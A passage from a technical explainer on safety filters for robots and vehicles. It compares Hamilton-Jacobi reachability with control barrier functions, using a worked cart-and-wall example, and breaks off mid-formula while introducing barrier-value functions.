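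Solvers for the continuous equation use the same kind of grid but estimate the gradient ∇V from neighbouring values and move V backwards in time. Each time step must be short enough that no change travels further than about one cell. Doubling the resolution of a three-variable grid therefore requires eight times as many points and twice as many time steps. Wabersich and colleagues computed the safe set of their inverted pendulum on a grid of 101 angles by 201 angular velocities, which took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. This set was considerably larger than the one they had derived from a linear override controller, and the filter that used it intervened less often.

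Much of the literature describes the same computation as finding the "backward reachable tube" of the failure set, which contains every state from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon. For a long enough horizon, the tube consists of all states outside the maximal safe set.

### From the table to a filter

A safety filter looks up the values of the possible next states in the stored tables and passes the proposed action u if V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance d within the bound. Otherwise, it applies the safest action, the one whose worst-case next state has the highest value.

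This filter is least-restrictive, meaning that it changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the maximal safe set under some disturbance within the bound. The recursion implies that V(x) cannot exceed the best worst-case value of the next state, so if V(x) is nonnegative, the safest action keeps the value nonnegative and passes this check.

Suppose the cart is 6 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, with gusts of up to 0.5 m/s². The value of this state is 0.67 m. After 0.1 s of full acceleration, the value could be as low as −0.43 m, so the filter rejects this action. Coasting for 0.1 s would keep the value at 0.13 m or more, so the filter allows it. Full braking for 0.1 s would keep the value at 0.67 m in the worst case and raise it to 0.80 m if there is no gust.

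At the boundary, any action that keeps V from falling maintains safety, so a minimal-change filter is also possible. Fisac and colleagues still prefer the safest action because it raises V the most, which helps if the model is slightly wrong. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compared several filters built from the same value function on a simulated blimp that had to fly between spherical obstacles. The switching filter needed the least computing time because it only reads off an action, but its controls chattered because the safest action is usually an extreme one.

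### Every level is a safe set

The boundary of the maximal safe set is the level V = 0, but for any number α ≥ 0, the states with V(x) ≥ α also form a safe set. This is because, if V(x) ≥ α, the recursion guarantees an action that keeps V at or above α in the next state, whatever the disturbance, and the same argument applies to every later state. Fisac and colleagues prove the corresponding result for continuous time.

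For the cart, the states with V ≥ 1 are those from which it can always stop at least 1 m from the wall. This set is controlled-invariant, unlike the fixed margin p ≥ 1, so an engineer who wants a buffer should require a minimum value of V rather than a minimum distance.

Such a buffer also protects against some errors in the model. Fisac and colleagues show that the set V ≥ α remains invariant under the safest actions if the disturbance bound is correct on the surface V = α, even if it is wrong elsewhere. If the floor is slippery only in the last metre before the wall, for example, the level V = 0 no longer guarantees safety, because a cart on it may have to brake on that stretch. The level V = 1 still works, since a cart that stays above it never reaches the slippery part. However, the engineer has to know where the model can be trusted, or find out during operation, as described in "When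 the model of the system is wrong".

### Errors of the grid

The safety guarantee holds for the exact value function, and the stored one is an approximation. When Borquez and colleagues tested their switching filter on a simulated blimp, with a grid of 81 × 81 × 41 × 21 points, the blimp slightly entered the obstacles. They attribute this to the grid spacing and time step length, which delayed the switch until V was already below zero. For a real wheeled robot, they used a finer grid, with a spacing of 2 cm in position and 2° in heading, and set the filter to switch at V = 0.05 instead of zero. The robot reached its goal without touching anything.

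Wabersich and colleagues used a buffer of 0.02 for their pendulum. HJ reachability in principle finds the largest safe set, but the buffer made the HJ filter's set slightly smaller than that of a predictive filter with a long enough horizon.

It is hard to say in general how large the buffer must be. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one from Stanford. On Air3D, the two differed by four grid cells out of about 11,200. On a pursuit problem with four state variables, their solver's default settings gave a doomed region about 7% smaller. Most of the difference arose at the edge of the grid, where the doomed region extended past the boundary and the two programs extrapolated values differently. With matching settings, they agreed to within 0.6%. Neither program had a bug, but with the default settings, a filter built on Weekly and Bayen's solver would have allowed some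 states that one built on the Stanford solver forbade.

V can also have kinks, where its gradient does not exist. A car driving straight at the middle of an obstacle may escape equally well by turning hard left or hard right, but if it points slightly to one side, one turn is better. V therefore bends sharply as a function of heading where the better turn changes. The theory handles kinks with "viscosity solutions", a generalised notion of a solution to the equation. In a filter, a minimal-change rule that relies on ∇V is undefined at a kink. Borquez and colleagues tried the gradient from each side of the kink in one such example, and the car avoided the obstacle both times.

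### The cost of each additional variable

The main limit of the method is the size of the grid. With 100 points per state variable and 8 bytes per value, the table for V alone grows as follows:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

A full model of a rigid drone needs twelve variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. Memory use grows exponentially with the number of variables, and computing time grows at least as fast. This is known as the curse of dimensionality. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, as does *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024). Even six variables require a grid much coarser than 100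 points per variable.

Recent progress has made grid computations faster rather than larger. Weekly and Bayen's solver, published in November 2026, runs on a single workstation graphics card. It computes the Air3D set with 51 points per variable in 9 milliseconds, and a four-variable pursuit problem with 31 points per variable in 16 milliseconds. A robot with a model this small can compute a new table many times a second as the wind or the obstacles change, instead of relying on one computed before the mission.

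The exponential growth remains, as Weekly and Bayen acknowledge. With 51 points per variable instead of 31, the four-variable problem takes 0.22 seconds. At the same speed per grid point, six variables would take about ten minutes. Even at 4 bytes per value, one copy of the values would need 70 gigabytes of memory, more than the card's 20.

Engineers therefore try to use few variables, as Fisac and colleagues did with the point-mass model of their quadrotor. The disturbance bound has to cover whatever such a model leaves out, so a simpler model usually means a smaller safe set. Others replace the grid with a neural network, which can handle many more variables but lacks the grid's guarantee of convergence ("Safe sets approximated by neural networks").

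### Splitting a system into parts

Some systems with many variables consist of smaller ones that hardly affect each other. For example, an overhead crane in a room with four walls might move north–south and east–west, with a separate motor for each direction. Its state has four variables, two positions and two speeds. Each direction can be treated as a separate cart on a track. The crane is safe exactly if both carts are, so its value function is the smaller of the two carts' value functions. Two grids of 10⁴ points can therefore replace one of 10⁸ without loss of accuracy.

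In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) extended this idea to parts that share variables and controls. Their main example is a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its east–west and north–south positions both depend on the heading but not on each other, so the three-variable system splits into two parts, each with one position and the heading. With 251 points per variable, the full computation took about 80 minutes, while the two smaller ones took about 30 seconds together and produced an indistinguishable set.

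Whether the split is exact depends on the shape of the failure set. A car hits a square obstacle only if it is within the square's width and length at the same time. To avoid the square at a given moment, the car only has to miss it in one direction, so if either part of the split can escape, the car can steer entirely for that part. The states from which the car cannot avoid being in the square at that moment are therefore exactly those from which neither part can escape.

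Walls on two sides are different because the car has to avoid both with a single steering wheel, and steering away from one may take it into the other. The crane has the same problem if its motors share a power supply that can deliver full braking in only one direction at a time. Suppose it is 4 m from a wall in each direction and moving toward both at 4 m/s. Each cart alone can barely stop in time, so the split analysis classifies the state as safe, but the crane will hit at least one wall. This error is dangerous because the computed safe set includes states that are unsafe.

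A filter must also account for collisions at any moment, not just at a given one. A car may be within the obstacle's width at one moment and within its length at another without ever touching it, so Chen and colleagues combine the parts separately for each moment and then merge the results. This can still miss a doomed state if every manoeuvre from it ends in a collision but different manoeuvres collide at different times. Chen and colleagues prove that the merged result includes every doomed state as long as the doomed set for each single moment in the period is nonempty.

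Disturbances that act on both parts make the result too cautious. The computation for each part uses the wind that is worst for that part, although the real wind cannot blow in two directions at once. For an obstacle like the square, the computed safe set is still safe but smaller than necessary.

Chen and colleagues used this method to compute sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. Ten is also the highest number of state variables in Ganai and colleagues' table for HJ methods of this kind. Any part that does not split further is still limited to about six variables.

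### Starting from an old solution

If only the disturbance bound or the brakes have changed, the computation can start from the old value function instead of the margin function. Both Hsu and colleagues and Wabersich and colleagues list this technique, called a warm start, among the ways to reduce the computation the method needs. It can save many passes over the grid, but it does not shrink the grid.

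For any function that satisfies the recursion, even one smaller than V, the set where it is nonnegative is safe, by the same argument as for the levels of V. A warm start that has fully converged may therefore be too cautious, but it is never unsafe.

If the old values are too high, the recursion converges to the exact solution. Suppose the engineer computed p − v²/4 for the cart without gusts and now adds gusts of up to 0.5 m/s². The old values are now too high, so the recursion lowers them until they reach the new solution, p − v²/3. Until then they overstate the cart's safety, and the filter must not use them.

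If the old values are too low, the outcome depends on the solver. When the gusts disappear again, the plain recursion raises the cart's values back to p − v²/4, but for other systems it can stop at a smaller solution, such as the function that equals −1 everywhere. Some solvers, including Weekly and Bayen's, only let values decrease during the computation. Starting from the old table, such a solver would keep p − v²/3, and the filter would still require 5.33 m at 4 m/s when 4 m is enough.

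## Control barrier functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the maximal safe set, but its grid limits it to about six state variables. With a control barrier function (CBF), an engineer instead proposes a safe set, usually by writing down a formula, and then checks that the available actions can keep the system inside it. The check needs no grid because it only concerns how fast the formula's value changes in each state. The main difficulty is finding a formula that passes the check. Wabersich and colleagues list walking robots, robotic arms and a racing drone among the machines on which CBF filters have run.

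### Slowing down near the boundary

A CBF is a smooth function h of the state that is nonnegative exactly on the proposed safe set. In every state of this set, at least one allowed action u must satisfy the condition

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and strictly increasing. It therefore lets h fall quickly when h is large, slowly when h is small, and not at all when h is zero. The most common choice is α(h) = c·h with a positive constant c.

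Suppose the cart had no inertia, so the controller could set its speed v directly. If h is the distance p to the wall, then ḣ is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ c·p. With c = 0.5 per second, the cart may approach at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, and it must stand still at the wall. A larger c lets it keep its speed for longer.

For α(h) = c·h, the proof that the system never leaves the set is short. Multiply h by e^(ct), where t is the time. The product changes at the rate (ḣ + c·h)·e^(ct), which is never negative as long as the actions satisfy the condition. The product therefore never falls below its initial value h(0), and so

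h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−ct)

If h is nonnegative at the start, it stays nonnegative.

For other choices of α, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. The theorem is that a system stays in the set if and only if ḣ is nonnegative everywhere on the boundary, where h = 0. The CBF condition guarantees that ḣ is nonnegative there because α(0) = 0. The theorem also requires the slope of h to be nonzero on the boundary, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) notes that the earlier paper did not state this requirement. If h were p³ for the cart without inertia, the slope would be zero at the wall and ḣ would be −3p²v, which is also zero there at any speed. A cart that drove through the wall would then pass the test on the boundary.

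Outside the set, h is negative, so the condition requires h to rise, which moves the system back toward the set and gives some protection against disturbances. If a disturbance can lower ḣ by up to w, h can fall no lower than −w/c. For the cart without inertia and c = 0.5, a gust that pushes it toward the wall at 0.2 m/s could move it at most 0.4 m past the boundary, so the engineer could place the boundary 0.4 m in front of the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) develops the general form of this idea, in which a slightly larger set is invariant. The protection only works if some action can still raise h outside the set. The real cart has no such action when its spare distance is negative and it is moving toward the wall.

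### Discrete time

When the controller acts in steps, the condition compares h in the next state x′ with h in the present state x:

h(x′) ≥ (1 − q)·h(x), with 0 < q ≤ 1

After n steps, h is at least (1 − q)ⁿ times its initial value, so it never becomes negative. With q = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in the set, which is what the monitor of an ordinary safety filter checks. A smaller q also slows the approach to the boundary.

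In discrete time, the engineer has to check every state in the set. Wabersich and colleagues point out that Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart here. A system can be well inside the set at one step and outside it at the next, without ever being on the boundary.

### The origin of the condition

Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer defined the first control barrier functions in 2007. They built on barrier certificates, functions that prove the safety of a system whose controller is already fixed. Their condition required an action with ḣ ≥ 0 in every state, so h could never fall. If h is the cart's spare distance, only full braking keeps it from shrinking while the cart approaches the wall, so the cart would have to brake fully even if the wall were a kilometre away. According to Wabersich and colleagues, Wieland and Allgöwer's controller also could not take another controller's proposed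 action as an input, so it could not serve as a safety filter.

Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada relaxed the condition in 2014. They first used functions that grow to infinity at the boundary, such as 1/h. The 2016 paper also used h itself, which stays finite at the boundary and gave smoother control in simulations of a car. Ames and colleagues proved that if any suitable controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded set, then, for some α, h satisfies the condition that it fall no faster than α(h).

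### The quadratic program

In most models of robots and vehicles, forces and torques enter linearly. The dynamics then have the form

ẋ = F(x) + G(x)u

and the rate of change of h is also linear in the action: ḣ = ∇h·F(x) + ∇h·G(x)u. If the task policy proposes the action u₀, the filter looks for the closest action that satisfies the condition:

minimise |u − u₀|² subject to ∇h·F(x) + ∇h·G(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

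This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Ames and colleagues report that related programs have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on model cars.

With one constraint and no limits on the action, the solution has a simple formula. Let b be the vector ∇h·G(x), and let r be the amount by which the proposed action satisfies the condition:

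r = ∇h·F(x) + b·u₀ + α(h(x))

If r is nonnegative, the filter passes u₀ unchanged. Otherwise, it has to move u₀ to the edge of the region of acceptable actions. This edge is a flat plane perpendicular to b, so the shortest way there is along b. Moving by λb raises ḣ by λ|b|², and the filter needs to raise it by −r. The result is

u = u₀ − r·b/|b|²

For the approaching cart, let h be the spare distance p − v²/4, which changes at the rate −v(1 + a/2). At 6 m and 4 m/s, h is 2 m. Suppose the task policy proposes full acceleration, 2 m/s², and c is 1 per second. Then b is −2 and r is −4 − 4 + 2 = −6, and the formula gives a = 2 − 3 = −1. The cart brakes at 1 m/s², half its maximum. With c = 2 the filter would let it coast, and with c = 4 it would let it accelerate fully. The safe set is the same in all three cases, and c only determines how early the filter intervenes.

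This early intervention makes the control smoother. On the inverted pendulum where Wabersich and colleagues' switching filter chattered, their CBF filter changed the torque gradually, except for jumps where the proposed torque also jumped.

A computer that solves the program only once per step can let the system cross the boundary, like the digital filter described earlier, if c is too large for the length of the step. If the cart is moving at 4 m/s with 0.5 m of spare distance and c = 20 per second, the condition allows h to fall at up to 10 m/s. Full acceleration makes h fall at only 8 m/s, so the filter allows it, but a 0.1 s step then uses up 0.82 m, which is more than the 0.5 m available.

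The discrete-time condition avoids this error but is harder to solve. The cart's spare distance after the step contains the square of its new speed, which depends on the action, so the constraint is no longer linear in the action. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the quadratic program then has quadratic constraints.

### When the action does not appear

Setting h = p doesn't work for the real cart, because the cart's action is its acceleration, which does not appear in ḣ = −v. The motor therefore can't change whether the condition v ≤ c·p holds at a given moment, and b is zero in the formula for the quadratic program. An engineer who didn't know the cart's stopping formula would probably still try h = p, since it is negative exactly when the cart has hit the wall.

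The acceleration appears only in the second derivative of p. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, define the relative degree of a function as the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears. For h = p, the relative degree is two, which is normal in robotics because motors produce forces, and a force changes a position only through acceleration. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues gives the example of a walking robot that has to place its feet on stepping stones. The limits are on the foot's position, but the robot controls the torques in its joints.

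The usual repair is a high-order CBF. It turns the condition that the action cannot influence directly into a new function:

ψ = ḣ + α₁(h)

The filter enforces the CBF condition for ψ instead, ψ̇ ≥ −α₂(ψ). The proof applies twice, first to show that ψ stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative, so ḣ ≥ −α₁(h) at all times, and then to show that h stays nonnegative too. For a relative degree of three or more, the engineer repeats the construction. When all the α functions are linear, the result is called an exponential CBF.

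For the cart with α₁(p) = kp, the new function is ψ = kp − v, so the filter must keep v ≤ kp as well as p ≥ 0. This means the cart must stay at least 1/k seconds from the wall at its current speed. Because ψ̇ = −kv − a contains the acceleration, the quadratic program can now find an action.

### Brakes that are too weak

The proof for high-order CBFs assumes that an action satisfying the condition always exists. This would be true for the cart if the motor could deliver any acceleration. With brakes limited to 2 m/s², whether such an action always exists depends on k.

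When the cart is on the boundary v = kp, its speed has to fall at the rate kv to stay within the limit as the distance shrinks. With k = 1, a cart that is 4 m from the wall and approaching at 4 m/s needs to brake at 4 m/s², twice its maximum, so the quadratic program has no solution. The cart could still stop just in time, but it will violate v ≤ p on the way, so the proof no longer applies.

When the cart is 6 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, it still satisfies v ≤ p, but it needs 9 m to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. The proposed "safe" set therefore contains states from which a crash is unavoidable.

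*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes cases where the set is fine and only the functions that describe it need changing from cases where the set itself contains unrecoverable states. Adjusting α cannot help in the second case. In the paper's simulation of a vehicle between two walls, the program lost its solution, and doubling the constant in α restored one only temporarily. Likewise, for the cart at 6 m and 6 m/s, setting k = 2 and α₂(ψ) = 2ψ gives the program a solution again and even lets the cart coast, but the cart's state is still unrecoverable.

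A smaller k works if the engineer also limits the speed. With k = 0.5 and a speed limit of 4 m/s, the cart never needs to brake harder than 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s², which is within its braking capacity. Full braking satisfies both conditions everywhere in the set, so the program always has a solution. However, the cart must be at least 8 m from the wall to drive at 4 m/s, although it can stop in 4 m. At 1 m/s it must be at least 2 m away, which is eight times its stopping distance.

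The design rule for exponential CBFs in the 2019 overview makes k harder to choose. The starting state must satisfy v ≤ kp, so k must be at least the initial value of v/p. A cart that starts fast and close to the wall therefore needs a large k, but a large k requires strong brakes. The rule assumes that the controller can produce any acceleration it needs.

A curved limit on speed fits the cart better than a straight one. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) considers the same system and suggests limiting the speed to √(2·a_max·p), where a_max is the strongest available braking. For the cart, this limit is 2√p, and v ≤ 2√p is equivalent to p ≥ v²/4. The high-order construction gives this set if α₁(p) is 2√p instead of k·p, but the square root is infinitely steep at p = 0, where Xiao and Belta's definition requires a finite slope. Xiao and Belta tried square-root, linear and quadratic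 functions in simulations of one car following another, and the results depended heavily on the choice. They also suggest multiplying the α functions by adjustable factors to reduce conflicts with the action limits.

A candidate can also fail under limited braking when its relative degree is one. Ames and colleagues' 2016 paper begins with a common driving rule that the distance D to the car in front should be at least 1.8 seconds times one's own speed v. The function h = D − 1.8v contains the speed, so the wheel force appears in its first derivative. In a simulation, the filter kept the required distance only by exceeding the car's intended limits on acceleration and braking.

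A function can also fail because its slope is zero at a point inside the set. Suppose a cart moves between walls at x = −1 and x = 1, where x is its position in metres. The function h = 1 − x² covers both walls at once, but *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries* (2025) shows that the acceleration drops out of the high-order condition at x = 0, where h is at its maximum. If the cart passes the middle too fast, no action can satisfy the condition. The paper instead uses a separate function for each wall.

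### Slack variables

A filter has to output some action even when its program has no solution. Many designs therefore add a slack variable δ, which measures how far the action may violate the condition. *V-OCBF* (2025) writes the program as

minimise |u − u₀|² + λδ² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) + δ ≥ 0

where λ is a large penalty. A solution now always exists, because a large enough δ satisfies the constraint for any action. For the cart at 6 m and 6 m/s with k = 1, the program returns full braking and a δ of 4 m/s², which is the missing braking power. The cart still crashes.

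Slack can also cause a violation that the original program would have prevented. Suppose h is the spare distance and the cart is 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s, so h is zero. The original program commands full braking, and the cart stops at the wall. With slack, λ = 100 and a task policy that proposes full acceleration, the optimal solution is to brake at 1.99 m/s² and accept a small δ. That braking is slightly too weak, so the cart can no longer stop in time. Raising λ makes the error smaller but never removes it.

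V-OCBF reports that the slack variable δ stayed close to zero in its experiments, which is encouraging but not a proof. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states that, in general, slack guarantees a solution but not that the solution is safe. The engineer can at least record δ and treat a large value as an alarm.

Which constraints the slack relaxes also matters. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) relaxes only the barrier conditions and always enforces the physical limits on the inputs. Otherwise, the program could return a solution that requires more braking than the machine can produce. Ames and colleagues relax the task instead. Their cruise control has one constraint that moves the car toward its desired speed and another that keeps it at a safe distance. Only the speed constraint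 has slack, so when the two conflict, the car departs from its desired speed and the safety proof remains valid.

### Writing a valid function by hand

The most common starting point for constructing a CBF is the stopping distance. For the cart, it gives the spare distance, which satisfies the CBF condition throughout the safe set because full braking always keeps the spare distance from decreasing. The spare distance is also the cart's safety value function, a connection discussed in "Choosing between the two methods, and combining them".

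The 2016 paper uses the same idea to keep a car in its lane. The car's centre may be at most 0.9 m from the middle of the lane, and the sideways acceleration may be at most 0.3 times gravity. If y is the offset toward one side and w the speed in that direction, the function is

h = 0.9 − y − w²/(2·a_max)

A car that drifts sideways at 1 m/s needs 0.17 m to stop drifting, so it must still have at least that much room.

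To fix their cruise control, Ames and colleagues assumed that the car in front brakes as hard as it can and that the following car does the same. They calculated how much the gap between the cars could shrink. The exact answer requires several cases, depending on which car stops first, so they also derived a simpler, more cautious function. With either function, the simulated car started braking earlier and stayed within its force limits.

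Calculations like these require the engineer to know the worst that can happen and the best response to it. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* describes a version for movement in a plane. This version places a straight line between the robot and an obstacle and requires the robot to keep enough distance to brake before reaching the line. It also works for moving obstacles, but only if they don't accelerate or rotate.

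When the best response is not obvious, engineers often guess a simple shape for the safe set. For their pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues tried an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity. They first checked the states in which the torque has no immediate effect on h, because in all other states a strong enough torque can satisfy the condition. They then chose the ellipse's size based on the limits on torque, angle and angular velocity. The resulting safe set was considerably smaller than the one from HJ reachability. The 2016 paper called designing CBFs for limited actions an open question when the relative degree is two or more, and Wabersich and colleagues still describe finding CBFs under such limits as an open problem.

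Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) add in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that the engineer usually does not know how large the largest safe set is, so cannot tell how much of it a handmade function excludes. This is one reason researchers also train neural networks to serve as CBFs ("Safe sets approximated by neural networks").

### Searching with sums of squares

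If polynomials describe the model and the failure set, a computer can search for a polynomial h. The search relies on the fact that a sum of squares, such as (v/2)² + (p − 1)², is never negative. Testing whether a polynomial is a sum of squares is a standard optimisation problem, and is much easier than testing directly whether the polynomial is nonnegative everywhere.

The 2019 overview gives two conditions. They use the same margin function g as HJ reachability and a controller that the engineer has chosen in advance and that respects the limits on the action. Apart from a small constant that makes one inequality strict, they are:

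- s₁·g − h is a sum of squares. Then h cannot be positive in a failure state.
- ḣ + c·h − s₂·h is a sum of squares, where ḣ is the rate of change under the chosen controller. Then the CBF condition holds wherever h ≥ 0.

The multipliers s₁ and s₂ must also be sums of squares. For the cart, let g = p and h = p − v²/4, with a controller that always accelerates away from the wall at 2 m/s². With s₁ = 1, the first expression is v²/4, which is the square of v/2. Under this controller ḣ is zero, so with s₂ = c the second expression is also zero. Both expressions are sums of squares, so h is a valid CBF. It is slightly too conservative, because it also excludes carts that are close to the wall and moving away from it quickly.

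Finding h and the multipliers at the same time is harder, because the product s₂·h then has unknowns in both factors, which standard software cannot handle. Engineers therefore alternate between fixing h to solve for s₂ and c, and fixing s₂ and c to improve h. This requires a reasonable first guess for h, and the result may be far from the largest safe set.

As variables are added, a polynomial's size grows much more slowly than a grid's. A polynomial of degree four in twelve variables has 1,820 coefficients, while a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10²⁴ points. But a low-degree polynomial may not match the shape of the safe set, and searching for a high-degree one takes a lot of computation. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) uses sums of squares to search for a controller and a filter that together have no resting point inside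 the safe set other than the goal, so that the filtered system doesn't stop somewhere else.

### Functions from a backup controller

An override controller that respects the action limits can supply a CBF directly. For each state, let h be the smallest margin the system would ever have if this controller took over in that state. With full braking, this gives h = p − v²/4 for the approaching cart. A controller that brakes more gently also gives a valid CBF, but with a smaller safe set.

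The CBF condition for such a function always has a solution. While the override controller is acting, the smallest margin over the rest of the run cannot decrease, so ḣ is nonnegative and the controller's own action satisfies the condition. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) shows this on a system like the cart, then applies the idea to systems where h cannot be written as a formula. For these systems, the filter simulates the override controller while the machine is running.

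For a backup CBF, the engineer supplies the same three things as for model predictive shielding: an override controller, a time horizon and a small set that is known to be safe. Shielding only tests whether the simulated run succeeds, whereas a backup CBF also limits how fast the margins along this run may shrink, so it can correct the task policy gradually.

The filter must compute how the whole simulated run would change if the present state changed slightly, which takes more computation than the simulation alone. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the quadratic program contains one linear constraint for each simulated moment and another for reaching the small set at the end, so a longer horizon gives the filter more constraints to handle at every step.

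## Choosing between the two methods, and combining them

For the cart, HJ reachability and the CBF approach lead to the same function, the spare distance. Hsu and colleagues point out that, more generally, if the safety value function V has a continuous gradient, V is a valid CBF and its safe set is the maximal one. The two methods can therefore use the same function, but they differ in how engineers usually obtain it and in what the filter does with it.

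### Strengths and weaknesses

| | HJ reachability | Control barrier functions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the safe set | Maximal, apart from grid errors | Depends on the proposed function, usually smaller |
| General construction | Yes, the same computation for every model | No, each technique works for some systems |
| Cost in advance | Seconds to hours of computing, for at most about six state variables | Little computing for a handmade function, but often difficult design work |
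| Cost at run time | Table look-ups | A small quadratic program at each step |
| Action limits | Part of the computation | The engineer must show that an allowed action always exists |
| Disturbances | Part of the computation, as a worst case | Absent from the basic definition, added in robust versions |
| Usual intervention | Sudden switch to the safest action | Gradual correction |
| New obstacle | Requires a new computation, perhaps with a warm start | Requires one more constraint, which may conflict with the others |

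Li (2021), in *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis*, gives a similar table, which rates HJ reachability as slow (seconds to hours) and CBFs as fast (milliseconds). These times measure different tasks, since the hours are for computing a safe set and the milliseconds are for using an existing CBF. Once V is stored in a table, an HJ filter is fast too. Li separately rates CBFs as hard to design and HJ computations as easy to set up.

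The row on disturbances also leaves out some of the work a CBF requires. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach of tightening the CBF condition by the most that a disturbance could lower ḣ. This is not enough if the safe set doesn't account for the disturbance. Suppose gusts can push the cart toward the wall with up to 0.5 m/s², and the filter still uses h = p − v²/4. At 5 m and 4 m/s, h is 1 m. Under full braking against the worst gust, h falls at 1 m/s, the fastest rate that the condition with α(h) = h allows. Yet the cart needs 5.33 m to stop, so the gusts can drive it into the wall. The engineer has to find a new function, here p − v²/3, whereas an HJ solver computes it once one number is changed.

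New obstacles are easy to describe in both methods. For HJ reachability, the new margin function is the smallest of the margins to the individual obstacles, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. A CBF filter can add a constraint for the new obstacle without recomputing anything, but Li notes that there may be no action that satisfies all the constraints together. The crane with a shared power supply has this problem because each wall alone has a valid CBF, but near a corner both constraints can require full braking at once.

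For a system with few state variables and a fixed environment, HJ reachability is usually the better way to find the safe set, because it doesn't depend on a good guess and leaves out none of the safe states. A walking robot has dozens of variables, too many to compute the set on a grid, so its engineers need a CBF, a simulated override controller or a learned approximation.

### The set and the intervention are separate choices

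A filter can switch abruptly or correct gradually with either kind of set, although comparisons often treat abrupt switching as a property of HJ reachability and gradual correction as a property of CBFs. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, make this explicit for systems whose dynamics are linear in the action. For such systems, the CBF condition divides the possible actions into an allowed and a forbidden half. The condition for the safest action in HJ reachability does the same, with V in place of h and without the term α(h). Lavanakul and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, any such division keeps the system safe if, on the boundary of the safe set, it leaves enough actions to choose from and none of them leads out of the set. Inside the set, the designer can choose how early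 the filter intervenes.

Consider again the cart that is 6 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, without gusts. Its value V is 2 m. All of the following filters use this same value function, and therefore the same safe set:

| Filter | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| Switching, with a check every 0.1 s | 2 m/s² (any action) |
| CBF with α(h) = 4h | 2 m/s² (any action) |
| CBF with α(h) = h | −1 m/s² |
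| V may never decrease | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) explain the usual HJ switching filter as a response to the problem in the last row. The safest action never lets V decrease, so always applying it would be far too cautious. The filter therefore applies it only near the boundary.

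Suppose the task policy keeps proposing full acceleration. The switching filter allows two steps, which leave the cart 5.16 m from the wall, moving at 4.4 m/s, with 0.32 m of spare distance. Another step of full acceleration would use up 0.9 m, so the filter switches straight to full braking and holds it for 1.5 seconds. The CBF filter with α(h) = h starts braking immediately, at 1 m/s². If it can adjust the action continuously, the braking increases to about 1.6 m/s², short of the full 2 m/s², and then eases off while the cart creeps toward the wall.

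The smoother filter also changes safe actions. If a task policy were to coast for 0.4 seconds and then brake fully, the cart would stop 0.4 m from the wall. The switching filter would not interfere, but the CBF filter with α(h) = h would not let the cart coast at all. A steeper α reduces such unnecessary corrections but makes the necessary ones later and harsher. The control step length also limits α. Hsu and colleagues' safety proof for CBF filters requires α(h) to be less than h divided by the step length, so for steps of 0.1 s and α(h) = c·h, c must be below 10 per second. Even this bound does not account for the change in ḣ during a step.

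### Chatter at the boundary

In continuous time, a switching filter could switch infinitely often in a finite time if the task policy always pushes outward and the override controller always pushes back. Control engineers call this Zeno behaviour. No motor can do this, and the equations of motion may no longer have an ordinary solution.

Wabersich and colleagues recommend that the override controller stay in control for a minimum time after it takes over. They used 0.01 seconds for their pendulum. A short minimum still allows chatter, while with a long one the task policy rarely acts. Another common remedy is to blend the task policy's action with the safest action as V approaches the threshold, giving the safest action increasing weight.

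A CBF filter needs no minimum time because its correction grows gradually as the system approaches the boundary. But standard CBFs use only information about the present state, so Dallas and colleagues call them myopic. Using V as the CBF helps because V already accounts for the rest of the run, but the filter still minimises each correction separately.

### Barrier-value functions

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, combined the two methods by including the permitted rate of decrease in the HJ computation. Without disturbances and over an unlimited horizon, their control barrier-value function is

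B(x) = max over all controls of min over t ≥ 0 of e^(γt)·g(x(t))

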